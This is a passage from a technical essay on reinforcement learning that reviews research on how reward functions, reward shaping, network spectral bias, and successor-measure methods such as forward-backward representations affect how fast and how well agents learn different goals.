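3. In an altered bin, multiply the reward by a random number between −1 and 1. This multiplier stays the same for a given random seed, which determines the starting state, but differs between seeds.
4. Train a version of DQN for 10,000 episodes on either 1 seed or 100 seeds, then test it on the original reward.

With one seed, the agent learned the altered reward, most noticeably when p was 0.5 or 1. With 100 seeds, it learned the original reward despite the alterations when p was below 1, but its performance collapsed when p was 1. The researchers attribute this collapse to the network lacking the capacity to memorise so many random rewards.

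That explanation is doubtful, because a hundred seeds with three bins each give only 300 multipliers, and the network had more than 200,000 weights. The more likely obstacle is that the agent couldn't tell which seed it was playing. It observed the position and speed of the cart and the pole, but not the starting state that determined the multipliers. Averaged over the seeds, the reward in a bin is about 1 − p per step, or 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0 for the four settings. The original reward is therefore weakened but still present until p reaches 1. At p = 1, where performance collapsed, the altered reward looks to the agent much like fresh noise.

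Another experiment in the same paper supports this reading. An agent uncovered a hidden picture of a handwritten digit piece by piece and earned a reward for naming the digit correctly. When Zhang and colleagues randomised the labels, the agent still memorised all 10,000 training images, though it needed a larger network. That is far more than 300 facts, but here the agent could tell from the picture which one to recall.

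There was a similar contrast between 1 and 100 seeds with PPO on Thrower, in which a simulated arm throws a ball into a box. One seed was easy to memorise, while with 100 seeds the agent concentrated on the original reward. The hidden-seed explanation is weaker here because the box's position varies with the seed and could help the agent identify the seed.

The CartPole test is also fairly lenient. Its three wide bins leave only two places where the multiplier jumps, and almost any reward that favours keeping the pole up produces a good score on the original reward. An appendix describes CartPole agents as doing "quite well" with every bin altered, which is hard to reconcile with the reported collapse. The test is therefore weak evidence about patternless rewards in general. The random-label experiments are better evidence that networks can memorise, but they provide little evidence about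 how much longer memorising takes.

### The bias towards smooth functions

Networks learn slowly varying functions faster than rapidly varying ones, a tendency known as spectral bias. To see why, consider what happens when a network corrects its estimate for one state s′. To a first approximation, its estimate for another state s changes by

−2η · K(s, s′) · (error at s′)

where η is the learning rate and K, the neural tangent kernel, measures how far the two states' estimates depend on the same weights in the same way. In an ordinary network, K is large for similar states, so a correction for one pulls its neighbours in the same direction. This is helpful if the neighbours need the same correction. If they need the opposite one, the corrections largely cancel out.

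We can split the error into components, from slowly varying to rapidly varying. In the idealised case of a very wide network learning fixed targets, component i shrinks with training time t as

e^(−ηλᵢt)

where λᵢ is a property of the network. Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022), in *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation*, point out that λᵢ falls rapidly as the frequency rises. A component whose λ is a hundred times smaller needs a hundred times as many training steps to shrink by the same factor. *Spectral methods* (2026) describes this as an explanation for certain situations and some architectures rather than a general law.

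A patternless reward has as much rapid variation as slow variation. A network soon learns the broad differences between regions but takes far longer to learn the differences between neighbouring states. It can eventually learn these too, as the random-label experiments show. In deep reinforcement learning, though, the number of updates is limited, and the agent has to act on its estimates before it has finished learning.

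### From rewards to values

In deep Q-learning, the network has to fit values, not rewards, and values can be much smoother than the rewards they come from. Consider N states arranged in a ring. The agent receives a reward that depends on its current state, then steps left or right with equal probability. Any reward function on the ring is a sum of waves, where wave k rises and falls k times on the way round. If we average a wave over a state's two neighbours, we get the wave's height at that state multiplied by cos(2πk/N). The value V of a wave-shaped reward R is therefore a wave of the same frequency, with

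V = R + γ cos(2πk/N) V

and solving for V shows that the random policy's value function multiplies wave k by

1 / (1 − γ cos(2πk/N))

To choose a direction, the agent needs the difference in Q-value between stepping right and stepping left. This is γ times the difference between the values of the two neighbours, which multiplies wave k by

2γ sin(2πk/N) / (1 − γ cos(2πk/N))

With 100 states and a discount factor of 0.99, the multipliers are:

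| Wave k | Multiplier for the value | Multiplier for the difference between right and left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 83.7 | 10.4 |
| 5 | 17.1 | 10.5 |
| 25 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 50 (alternates at every state) | 0.5 | 0 |

A patternless reward contains all frequencies at about equal strength, but its values under the random policy consist mostly of slow waves, which a network learns quickly. The constant part doesn't help the agent choose a direction because it is the same everywhere. The other slow waves are enough to guide the agent towards the better parts of the ring.

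In the long run, however, the best policy is to alternate between the two adjacent states with the highest combined reward. Finding this pair requires fine detail that is mostly averaged out of the random policy's values. As the agent improves, it wanders less, which reduces the averaging and can make the values vary more sharply between neighboring states. A patternless reward may therefore be easy to learn approximately but hard to learn well.

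The smoothing also depends on the environment, because neighbouring states don't always lead to similar futures as they do on the ring. Yang and colleagues studied an environment, adapted from one by Dong and colleagues, in which the state is a number between 0 and 1 and the reward is that number. Each of the two actions moves the agent according to a randomly drawn function with ten kinks, so nearby states can soon end up far apart. The optimal values in this environment become rougher as the agent looks further ahead, and also as the discount factor rises from 0.1 to 0.99, whereas on the ring a higher discount factor makes them smoother.

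A network with four layers of 400 units fitted these values poorly after 400 passes through the data. Training it directly on the correct Q-values worked no better, so the moving targets of Q-learning did not cause the poor fit. Making the network three times as deep didn't help, but training the original one for 2,000 passes did, so the original network was already able to represent the values.

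Yang and colleagues got a perfect fit in 400 passes by first feeding the state through a layer of sine waves with adjustable frequencies. A value that changes rapidly with the state changes more slowly with this layer's output, which is the input to the rest of the network. The drawback of such methods is that a network that learns rapid variation easily also learns noise easily. *Beyond ReLU* (2025) tested DQN with Chebyshev polynomials, another set of wave-like features. On CartPole, where the value function is simple, polynomials up to degree 4 worked well, but performance collapsed when the degree went up to 8. On Acrobot, a harder task in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, degree 8 produced the better final policy. The best amount of smoothness therefore depends on the reward and the environment, so any choice of network favours some rewards over others.

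### Same task, different objectives

*In Reinforcement Learning, All Objective Functions Are Not Equal* (Laroche and van Seijen, 2018) measured how much the choice of objective can matter when exploration plays no part. In the task, an agent has to collect five fruits scattered over a five-by-five grid. The state consists of the positions of the agent and the remaining fruits, which gives 1,386,375 possibilities. Laroche and van Seijen calculated the correct values and trained a small network on 1,000 randomly chosen states, fewer than one in a thousand. The agent then used the network's estimates to move to the neighbouring cell with the highest value.

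They compared several objectives:

- The route objective is minus the number of moves needed to collect all the fruits by the shortest route.
- The discounted objective is the usual one in reinforcement learning. Each fruit is worth 1, discounted by the number of moves before the agent reaches it, and the agent collects them in the best order.
- The decomposed objective adds up γ^distance over the remaining fruits, with each distance measured from the agent's current position. It ignores the order of collection.

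The network learned the route objective worst and the discounted objective second worst. The decomposed objective was easier by about a factor of ten, and easier still when the network predicted a separate value for each fruit. The factor of ten comes from the discussion; the figure in the abstract is several orders of magnitude. The decomposed objective is likely easier because moving one fruit changes only one term of the sum. Under the other two objectives, it can change the best order for visiting the fruits, and therefore the distance to every later fruit.

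The researchers scored each policy by how many moves it took to collect all the fruits. The decomposed objective is the worst of the three if the agent optimises it perfectly, because it ignores the order in which the fruits are collected. With unlimited data, the network did much better when trained on the route and discounted objectives than any agent could with the decomposed one, so it could represent all three well enough. The ranking depended on the amount of data, and when data was scarce, the decomposed objective was the better choice because it was easier to learn, though slightly wrong.

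The discount factor γ also mattered, and values around 0.7 or 0.8 worked best. This may be because a network with limited accuracy is most likely to get the direction right when the difference in value between a good step and a bad one is large. If the only fruit left is three cells away, a step towards it leads to a value of γ² and a step away from it to a value of γ⁴. The difference is about 0.01 when γ is 0.1, 0.23 when γ is 0.8 and 0.02 when γ is 0.99.

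Laroche and van Seijen call this small experiment preliminary. The networks copied correct values instead of learning from rewards, so the experiment isolates one source of difficulty. In full reinforcement learning, the agent would also have to explore and work out the values from its own estimates.

### Parity, a simple rule that looks like noise

Some functions follow a short rule but have no pattern that a network can easily learn. The standard example is parity, which is whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd or even. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so every string has the opposite parity from all its nearest neighbours, like the wave on the ring that alternates at every state. If even one bit is hidden, the others give no information about the parity.

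Parity decides who wins at Nim. Two players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. When the heap sizes are written in binary, the player to move is losing if every column has an even number of ones, and winning otherwise. Heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1001 in binary, so the counts of ones, from the eights column to the units column, are 1, 2, 2 and 5. Taking the whole heap of nine makes the counts 0, 2, 2 and 4, which leaves the opponent in a losing position.

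Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style agent to play Nim. AlphaZero is the program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. Its network suggests moves and estimates who will win, a tree search uses these outputs to look ahead, and the network learns from the results of games the agent plays against itself. The only reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Zhou and Riis used five, six and seven heaps, with starting sizes of 1, 3, 5 and so on, and checked the network against the binary rule.

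| Heaps | Possible positions | Accuracy in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50%, no better than guessing |

With seven heaps, the network's suggested moves were hardly better than random ones. The starting position has three winning moves, and search had not settled on any of them after more than four million simulated continuations. The network made serious mistakes even with five heaps. When the heap sizes were 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move was to take seven from the last heap, but the network gave a probability of 97.4% to taking eight, and four million simulations didn't correct the mistake.

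Seven-heap Nim has fewer than half as many positions as the fruit task and vastly fewer than chess, so the number of states doesn't explain the failure. A network can usually make a reasonable guess about who is ahead in chess from most of the board, but in Nim even an almost complete view of the position may be useless.

Zhou and Riis ran two more experiments to test whether the network was at fault. First, they replaced it with a lookup table, changing nothing else. On five heaps, the table's suggested moves were about twice as accurate as the network's, reaching around 80%, but its predictions of the winner were no better. Second, they gave each player separate heaps, which makes taking one counter at a time the best strategy. The network learned this within ten rounds of training. This shows that the training program worked, but the strategy is too simple for the result to show that parity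 in particular was the problem. The lookup table experiment is stronger evidence, but only about choosing moves.

The difficulty appears to be in learning, although Zhou and Riis earlier described it as a representational bottleneck. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) sets a network's weights directly from the rule, without training, and the network then plays Nim with three heaps of up to seven counters perfectly in all 512 positions. A suitable network therefore exists, at least for small games, but is hard to find by trial and error.

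### Making parity easier to learn

Extra input can make the rule easier to find. *NIM*, a demonstration page at Queen Mary University of London, compares a network given only the current position with one also given the previous position. The first stays near chance, while the second can learn. If the previous position was losing, the change in a single heap contains all the information needed to restore the balance, so the network no longer has to combine every heap.

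Whether this trick works depends on the game. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) tried it on Chomp in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*. In Chomp, players take turns biting a rectangular piece out of a chocolate bar, and whoever has to eat the poisoned corner square loses. On square boards, the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned one and then mirroring the opponent's moves, and ordinary AlphaZero training led to correct play. On 9 by 10 and 10 by 11 boards, which have no known strategy this simple, the agent chose a best move only 61% and 47% of the time, respectively, and made a mistake on the first move of every game. Showing it the last three positions did not help. This may be because a bite changes the game less locally than removing counters from a heap does.

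Better feedback helped much more. Kong and colleagues used an exact solver to find the best moves and added a term to the training objective that rewarded the network for predicting them. On the 10 by 11 board, the agent then played all 60 test games without a mistake. On the 9 by 10 board, it played 34 of 60 perfectly and chose a best move 95% of the time. It found a best move in only 29 of 35 randomly generated positions on the larger board, so it hadn't fully mastered the game. But the network could learn to play much better than self-play had taught it. Both sides make many mistakes in a beginner's games, so the result is a noisy guide to which positions were good. The solver removes this noise, but only for games that someone has already solved.

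Breaking the calculation into steps can help even more. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to find the parity of 50 bits. Three quarters of its training examples gave only the answer. The rest gave the parity after each successive bit, so each step combined just two values. After more than ten million examples, the model's most likely answer was still no better than a guess.

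When training then switched to reinforcement learning with a reward for a correct final answer, accuracy rose to 100% almost immediately. The model had already learned to write out the steps and did so in about a quarter of its attempts, nearly always reaching the right answer. Its short answers were right only half the time. The reward therefore favoured the long answers until the model wrote them every time.

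The reward was the same parity function that networks fail to learn when they have to answer in one step, so its difficulty depended on what the model could do before reinforcement learning began. When the researchers switched to reinforcement learning too early, the model sometimes learned to write longer answers without getting them right, presumably because it had not yet mastered the individual steps.

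## Do different rewards for the same behaviour learn at the same speed?

The far corner, the patternless rewards and Nim differ from easier objectives in both the behaviour that earns a high return and the reward values the agent receives. To measure the effect of the reward values alone, we can change the reward function while keeping the best policy the same.

Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, compared reward functions that share an optimal policy. They used a small grid from a standard AI textbook, where the agent has to reach a goal and avoid lava. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to either side with probability 0.1 each. They fixed a target policy and drew about ten million reward functions, giving every cell a random number between −1 and 1. The target policy was optimal for 5,000 of these. They ran tabular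 Q-learning on each of the 5,000 for 10,000 steps and counted how often the agent's preferred action matched the target policy. The counts differed considerably between reward functions.

### Action gap and subjective discount

Sowerby and colleagues link learning speed to two properties of a reward function. The first is the action gap, the difference between the Q-values of the best action and the next best. These Q-values assume optimal play afterwards, instead of the random play assumed in the bound on the effective horizon. If the two actions are worth 0.50 and 0.10, the gap is 0.40, and the agent can choose correctly with much rougher estimates than if they were worth 0.50 and 0.49, a gap of 0.01.

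One test environment is a corridor of 60 cells with the goal at the far end, 59 moves away, and a discount factor of 0.95. At the start, moving into the wall wastes one step. If the only reward is 1 at the goal, the wasted step delays that reward, which lowers the discounted return by 0.95⁵⁹ − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.0024. If the agent instead loses 1 on every step until it arrives, the wasted step adds one more penalty at the end, which lowers the discounted return by 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.0485. The action gap is 20 times as large with the penalty, and Q-learning was faster with it.

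The step penalty probably speeds up learning by causing more exploration, rather than through its larger action gap. Under any policy, the Q-values with the step penalty are 20 times those with the goal reward, minus 20. Multiplying every value by 20 doesn't change which action a table-based learner prefers, but subtracting 20 does, because the table starts at 0. This produces the exploration that Koenig and Simmons had found with action penalties. An agent with the goal reward and a table starting at 1 would make the same choices as one with the step penalty and a table starting at 0. Action gaps are therefore comparable only between rewards on the same scale, and even then they don't account for the learner's initial values.

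The subjective discount is the lowest the discount factor can go without changing the optimal policy. Suppose an agent can end the episode by taking a reward of 0.5 on its next move, or take a reward of 1 three moves later. Waiting is better if γ³ is more than 0.5, so the subjective discount is about 0.79. If the designer cuts the smaller reward to 0.1, the subjective discount falls to about 0.46. With a discount factor of 0.95, the agent should wait in both cases, but under the second reward function a much more shortsighted agent should also wait.

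Among the 5,000 random rewards, a low subjective discount was a good but imperfect sign of fast learning. Sowerby and colleagues then used linear programming to design rewards with a low subjective discount and a large action gap. On the textbook grid, the usual reward is −0.04 per step, 1 at the goal and −1 in the lava. Their version changed the step reward to about −0.02 and the goal reward to about 0.61. This raised the number of correct choices in 100,000 steps from 83,666 to 88,364, a modest gain over a reward that was already sensible.

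In the corridor, a reward that looks helpful can also slow learning. When every third cell was a subgoal, where the agent lost only 0.7 instead of 1, it learned more slowly than with no subgoals. It learned much faster when the subgoal rewards rose gradually towards the goal than when they were constant. Of two reward functions that gave each cell its own value, the one with an action gap near zero did much worse than the optimised one.

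### Potential-based shaping

Designers often add extra rewards to guide the agent, which is known as reward shaping. The agent may then pursue the extra rewards instead of the goal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), describes an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle in a simulation. It earned a reward for riding towards the goal but lost nothing for riding away, so it rode in circles.

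Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to avoid this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually higher nearer the goal. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Consider a corridor of five cells. The agent starts in cell 1 and earns 1 for reaching cell 5, where the episode ends, and the discount factor is 0.9. Let the potential of each cell be its optimal value, with 0 for the goal because nothing follows it. The total reward for each move is then:

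| Cell | Potential | Reward for moving right | Reward for moving left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0 | −0.073 (into the wall) |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0 | −0.154 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.171 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | −0.19 |

Without the extra reward, an agent moving at random needs 20 moves on average to reach the goal for the first time, and only the last of those moves then gains value. With the extra reward, an agent whose table starts at 0 learns that a move is wrong as soon as it makes that move. If it always takes the action with the highest estimated value and breaks ties at random, it makes each wrong move at most once and reaches the goal within 11 moves.

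The best policy is unchanged because the extra rewards cancel out. Over an episode of T moves, the discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The final potential is 0, so the sum is −Φ(s₀), or −0.729 in the corridor, whatever route the agent takes. Going straight to the goal has a return of 0.729 without shaping and 0 with it. Bumping into the wall once before going to the goal has a return of 0.656 without shaping and −0.073 with it. The difference between the two routes is 0.073 with or without shaping.

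For the same reason, shaping lowers the Q-values of all the actions in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so every action gap stays the same. But the agent notices the gap sooner, because the 0.073 it loses by bumping into the wall is now an immediate penalty. Without shaping, that loss would emerge only after value had spread back from the goal. With this potential, even an agent with a discount factor of 0 would go right, so the subjective discount is 0.

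Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling, any other way of adding rewards for transitions can make the wrong policy optimal in some environment.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a Q-learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one without it whose Q-table starts at the potentials. In the 60-cell corridor, for example, a constant potential of 1 until the episode ends turns the goal reward into a loss of 0.05 per step, which is the step penalty on a smaller scale. The constant potential contains no information about where the goal is, but it changes how fast the agent learns. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this effect by shifting the whole potential up or down to suit the learner's initial Q-values.

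Reward shaping may help less when the learner already explores systematically. In *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, Dai (2022) studies the maximum expected hitting cost, which measures how much reward an agent can lose going from one state to another. This quantity helps determine how fast an optimistic learner improves, and Dai proves that shaping can change it by a factor of at most two.

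### Shaping with a neural network

Wiewiora's result is for tabular learning, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against assuming that it holds for neural networks. The effective horizon also predicted only roughly how much shaping would help PPO and DQN. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested shaping with PPO on two nine-by-nine grids. In each, a line of lava or wall with a single opening separates the agent from the goal, and the agent sees only a small square of cells around it. One shaping potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other used the length of the shortest open path. The table gives the average success rate over all of training, for ten runs each.

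| Obstacle | View | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava | 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava | 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall | 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall | 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

The shortest-path potential helped with lava, where unshaped agents mostly failed because they couldn't find the opening. The straight-line potential ignores the obstacle and gave no clear benefit. It also led agents into lava more often early in training. With the larger view, 53% of early episodes ended in lava, compared with 23% without shaping. Potentials were negative everywhere except at the end of an episode, where they had to be 0, so stepping into lava, which ended the episode, brought an immediate bonus. Halfway to the goal, this bonus was about 0.5, compared with 0.12 for the best step forward. The bonus cancels out over the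 episode, but a new agent responds to it before learning that.

With a wall and the smaller view, three of the ten shortest-path runs got stuck in loops and never learned, while every unshaped run succeeded. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried shifting the potential, but two of ten runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown. They also tested a bonus like the one in the bicycle example, which rewarded approaching the goal without penalising moves away from it. None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned the task.

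### Rewards that suit only one learner

If some rewards were simply better signals, they would be better for every learner. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its score is the number of steps it spends not hungry. Each reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers trained Q-learners on 5,196 of these functions and ranked them by the agents' scores.

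The rankings of reward functions were almost unrelated from one setting to another. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, the correlation was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05. One reward function gave the agent 0.1 on each step when it was neither hungry nor thirsty, and -1 on every other step. Agents trained with it were not hungry for roughly 5,000 to 20,000 of their 400,000 training steps when the discount factor was 0.99, and for about 87,000 to 102,000 when it was 0.8.

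Changing the discount factor can change which policy is optimal, so those comparisons mix learning speed with a change of objective. Changing the learning rate does not, so its low correlation is stronger evidence. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since each score averages only ten runs. Booth and colleagues also compared four algorithms on 107 rewards written by experts. PPO agreed somewhat with A2C, another algorithm that adjusts the policy directly (correlation 0.25), but not with a variant of DQN (−0.04).

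The 30 experts all had experience of reinforcement learning, and each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. Nearly all of them added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain score. 53% of them chose a final reward function that made the wrong policy optimal in at least some layouts. A common mistake was to rate each state by how good it seemed, without considering how rewards add up. One expert gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, which made it optimal to stand at the water and drink forever. Of the 22 experts whose reward functions the researchers could check for overfitting, 15 had discarded a reward function that did much better than their final choice with at least one standard algorithm.

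The same problem occurs with simulated humanoid robots. *FastTD3* (2025) reports that a reward tuned for PPO produced a natural walk with PPO but abrupt arm movements with the FastTD3 algorithm. When the reward was tuned for FastTD3 instead, with stronger penalties, PPO trained slowly and the robot walked too slowly.

### Two sets of rewards for the same robot tasks

Meta-World is a collection of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or moving an object to a target. Its maintainers later replaced all the reward functions, but researchers kept comparing results across the two versions. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas et al., 2025) retrained several methods with both sets of rewards. Each method trains one network on all the tasks at once. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

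| Method | 10 tasks, old rewards | 10 tasks, new rewards | 50 tasks, old rewards | 50 tasks, new rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.4 | 84.9 | 60.6 | 65.8 |
| PaCo | 26.2 | 73.6 | 18.6 | 58.4 |
| MOORE | 61.4 | 83.2 | 61.2 | 65.3 |

An earlier publication put MOORE at 88.7% on the ten tasks and Soft Modularization at 71.8%, but MOORE's figure came from the new rewards and Soft Modularization's from the old ones. When both used the new rewards, Soft Modularization was slightly ahead.

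McLean and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to reward scale. The old rewards for one task reached about 1,200 per step, while the new ones stay between 0 and 10 for every task, which makes it easier for one network to estimate all the Q-values. MAML, a method that learns how to adapt to new tasks, did about equally well with either version, probably because it handles reward scale differently. The comparison doesn't isolate learning speed, because for some tasks even a policy that optimised the old reward would rarely have succeeded.

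The new rewards were meant to let PPO learn every task within 20 million steps. When PPO did poorly on a task, the designers could add terms to the reward until it succeeded. PPO eventually reached a success rate of about 90% on at least 45 of the 50 tasks. But the rewards had been adjusted to fit PPO, which weakens the result as evidence that one algorithm can serve many goals equally well.

### The cost of a better signal

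These results partly support the idea that competence is goal-agnostic. An agent that fails to learn a behaviour with one reward function may learn it easily with another, so one failure doesn't show that the algorithm can't learn the behaviour. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a language model wrote eight reward functions for a robot arm that had to press a button. After a million steps of PPO with each, the success rate was 89% with the best and 0% with the worst.

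But a good signal requires knowledge that the plain reward doesn't. The potential in the five-cell corridor was the optimal value function, so the designer had already solved the task. Rougher potentials need less knowledge, but still some. For a grid where moves succeed 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which requires knowing where the goal is and how reliable the moves are. The shortest-path potential needs a map of the obstacles, which Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agent never observed. The method in Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla's *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) keeps changing the reward to suit the learner's current policy, but it needs a good target policy from the start.

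A designer without this knowledge has to search for a good reward, which also uses up experience. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* allows up to 40 policy trainings per search. At a million steps each, as in the button task, a full search takes 40 million steps to find a reward from which an agent can learn the behaviour in one million. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, found that the best reward weights and the best algorithm settings often depend on each other, so they searched for both together. Each search used as much training as 133 full runs with PPO, or 80 with SAC.

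Language models can supply some of the missing knowledge, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that the rewards they write don't usually have the potential-based form. A bonus that the agent can collect on every step may therefore teach it to put off finishing the task. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) avoids this by taking only the potentials from a model that can interpret images. Poor potentials may slow learning, but they can't change the optimal policy.

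A fair comparison between goals therefore has to include the effort of designing their rewards. If one goal needs 40 trial training runs before PPO can learn it and another needs none, the first takes more work, even if the final training runs take the same number of steps. Some of this work can be shared between goals. For example, a map of a maze supplies a shortest-path potential for any destination in it, but knowing that the arm should touch the button before pressing it helps with far fewer goals.

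## Can one agent be prepared for every reward?

The strongest case for goal-agnostic competence is that an agent might learn how its whole environment works without any reward, then use that knowledge for whichever reward it receives, just as a map of a maze helps with every destination in it.

### Separating the reward from the rest of the agent

An agent can have three separate parts. A world model predicts which state follows each action, a reward function scores the states, and a planner uses both to choose the actions with the highest predicted return. The designer can give this agent a new goal by replacing only the reward function.

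On the five-by-five board, the world model is a list of 100 facts, one for each action in each cell. The planner can work backwards, calculating the value of every action in every cell with one move left, then two, and so on up to eight. That takes 25 × 4 × 8 = 800 calculations, whether the reward is near, far or patternless. The tabular Q-learner, by contrast, needs some 7,500 steps just to come across the far reward. So with an accurate model and enough time to plan, competence is goal-agnostic.

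Agents trained with PPO or DQN have no separate part that the designer can replace when the reward changes, because the reward has influenced every weight in the network. An agent trained on the far reward will keep heading for the corner until further training changes its behavior. It may also lack knowledge that another reward would require, because nothing in its training pushed the network to represent features that didn't affect the far reward.

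Designers accept this inflexibility because it saves a great deal of computation. A planner has to search again for every new reward, and often at every decision. In a large environment it can't go through all the states as it does on the board. A trained policy needs most of its computation during training, and then chooses an action in one pass through the network. A fully general agent also has to learn and store everything that any reward might depend on, most of which is useless for the current one, and it can't take shortcuts that only work for one task. Competence can therefore be completely separated from goals, but this takes so much computation and memory that practical systems separate them only partly.

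One reply is that the experience gathered in preparation can be shared between goals. Jin and colleagues showed that, in small tabular problems, preparing for every reward takes about as much experience as learning a separate known reward for each state. On the board, preparation would therefore start to save experience after roughly 25 rewards. By the same estimate, a game with ten million states would need about ten million rewards, more than any designer is likely to have.

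Another reply is that an agent doesn't need a planner to have a replaceable reward. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, the agent learns a family of policies from reward-free experience. When it receives a reward function, it picks one with a short calculation and no further practice. Researchers call such agents behavioural foundation models, by analogy with language models that learn once from broad data and then serve many purposes.

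### The successor measure

Most of these methods rely on a quantity called the successor measure. Take the corridor of five cells again, but let the episode continue after the agent reaches cell 5. Suppose the agent's policy is always to move right, so that it ends up pushing against the wall in cell 5 for ever. With a discount factor of 0.9, we can count how often the agent's moves end in each cell, giving the first move a weight of 1, the second 0.9, the third 0.81 and so on. If the agent starts in cell 3 and follows its policy after the first move, the totals are:

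| First move | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Left | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 7.29 |

These discounted counts are the successor measure M of the policy. They depend on the environment and the policy, but not on the reward. To get a Q-value, we multiply each count by the reward for that cell and add up the results:

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) r(s′)

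If cell 5 gives a reward of 1 and the others give none, moving right has a Q-value of 9 and moving left has 7.29. If only cell 2 gives a reward of 1, moving right has a Q-value of 0 and moving left has 1. The same table gives the Q-values for any reward function.

However, the counts are correct only if the agent keeps moving right after its first move. Suppose the reward is in cell 2 and the agent is in cell 4. Under this policy, the agent will never reach cell 2, whichever way it moves first, so both Q-values are 0 and the agent can't tell from them that it should turn back. An agent that is ready for any reward therefore needs the successor measures of many policies, including the best policy for each reward.

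### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, compress all these successor measures into two networks. The backward network B turns a destination s′ into a list of d numbers. (Strictly, the destination is a state and an action.) The forward network F produces another list of d numbers from the current state, an action and a task vector z. The task vector is itself a list of d numbers, and each value of z picks out one policy in the family. Training aims for

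F(s, a, z) · B(s′) = M_z(s, a, s′) / ρ(s′)

where the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up, M_z is the successor measure of the policy for z, and ρ(s′) is how common s′ is in the training data. The policy for z always takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z.

The method has four steps:

1. The agent explores without any reward and stores what happens.
2. Training draws random task vectors and adjusts F and B until their products are consistent from one step to the next. The discounted visits from a state must equal the present visit plus γ times the visits from the state that follows.
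3. Once the agent has a reward function r, it averages r(s′)B(s′) over the stored data. The result is the task vector z_r.
4. The agent acts by taking the action with the highest F(s, a, z_r) · z_r.

Substituting the definition of z_r into F(s, a, z_r) · z_r shows why this works. The product becomes the sum of the successor measure times the reward, which is the Q-value of the agent's own policy under r. The agent already takes the action with the highest Q-value, so switching actions cannot improve its policy, which is therefore optimal. Touati and Ollivier prove that this holds for every bounded reward function.

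The simplest exact solution illustrates how much this guarantee requires. Let d be the number of state-action pairs, and let B assign each pair its own coordinate. The task vector is then the complete list of rewards, and F must contain the successor measure of the best policy for every possible list. The agent needs no planning when it receives a reward because F already contains the solution for it.

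The guarantee also assumes perfect training. If F · B is wrong by ε on average, the policy's return is within 3ε/(1 − γ) of the optimum for rewards between −1 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, that is 300ε. The quantity that F · B has to match averages 100, so an average error of 1% makes ε equal to 1 and allows a shortfall of 300, which is more than the largest possible difference between two policies' returns, 200. The agent may do much better than this worst case, but the bound is informative only when training is very accurate.

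The theorem also doesn't solve exploration, because it assumes that the data cover the environment. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) removed every leftward action from the data for a small maze, then tested whether agents trained on the remaining data could reach two different goals. The forward-backward agent overestimated the value of the actions it had never seen and reached neither goal. A version that lowers the values of unseen actions reached both.

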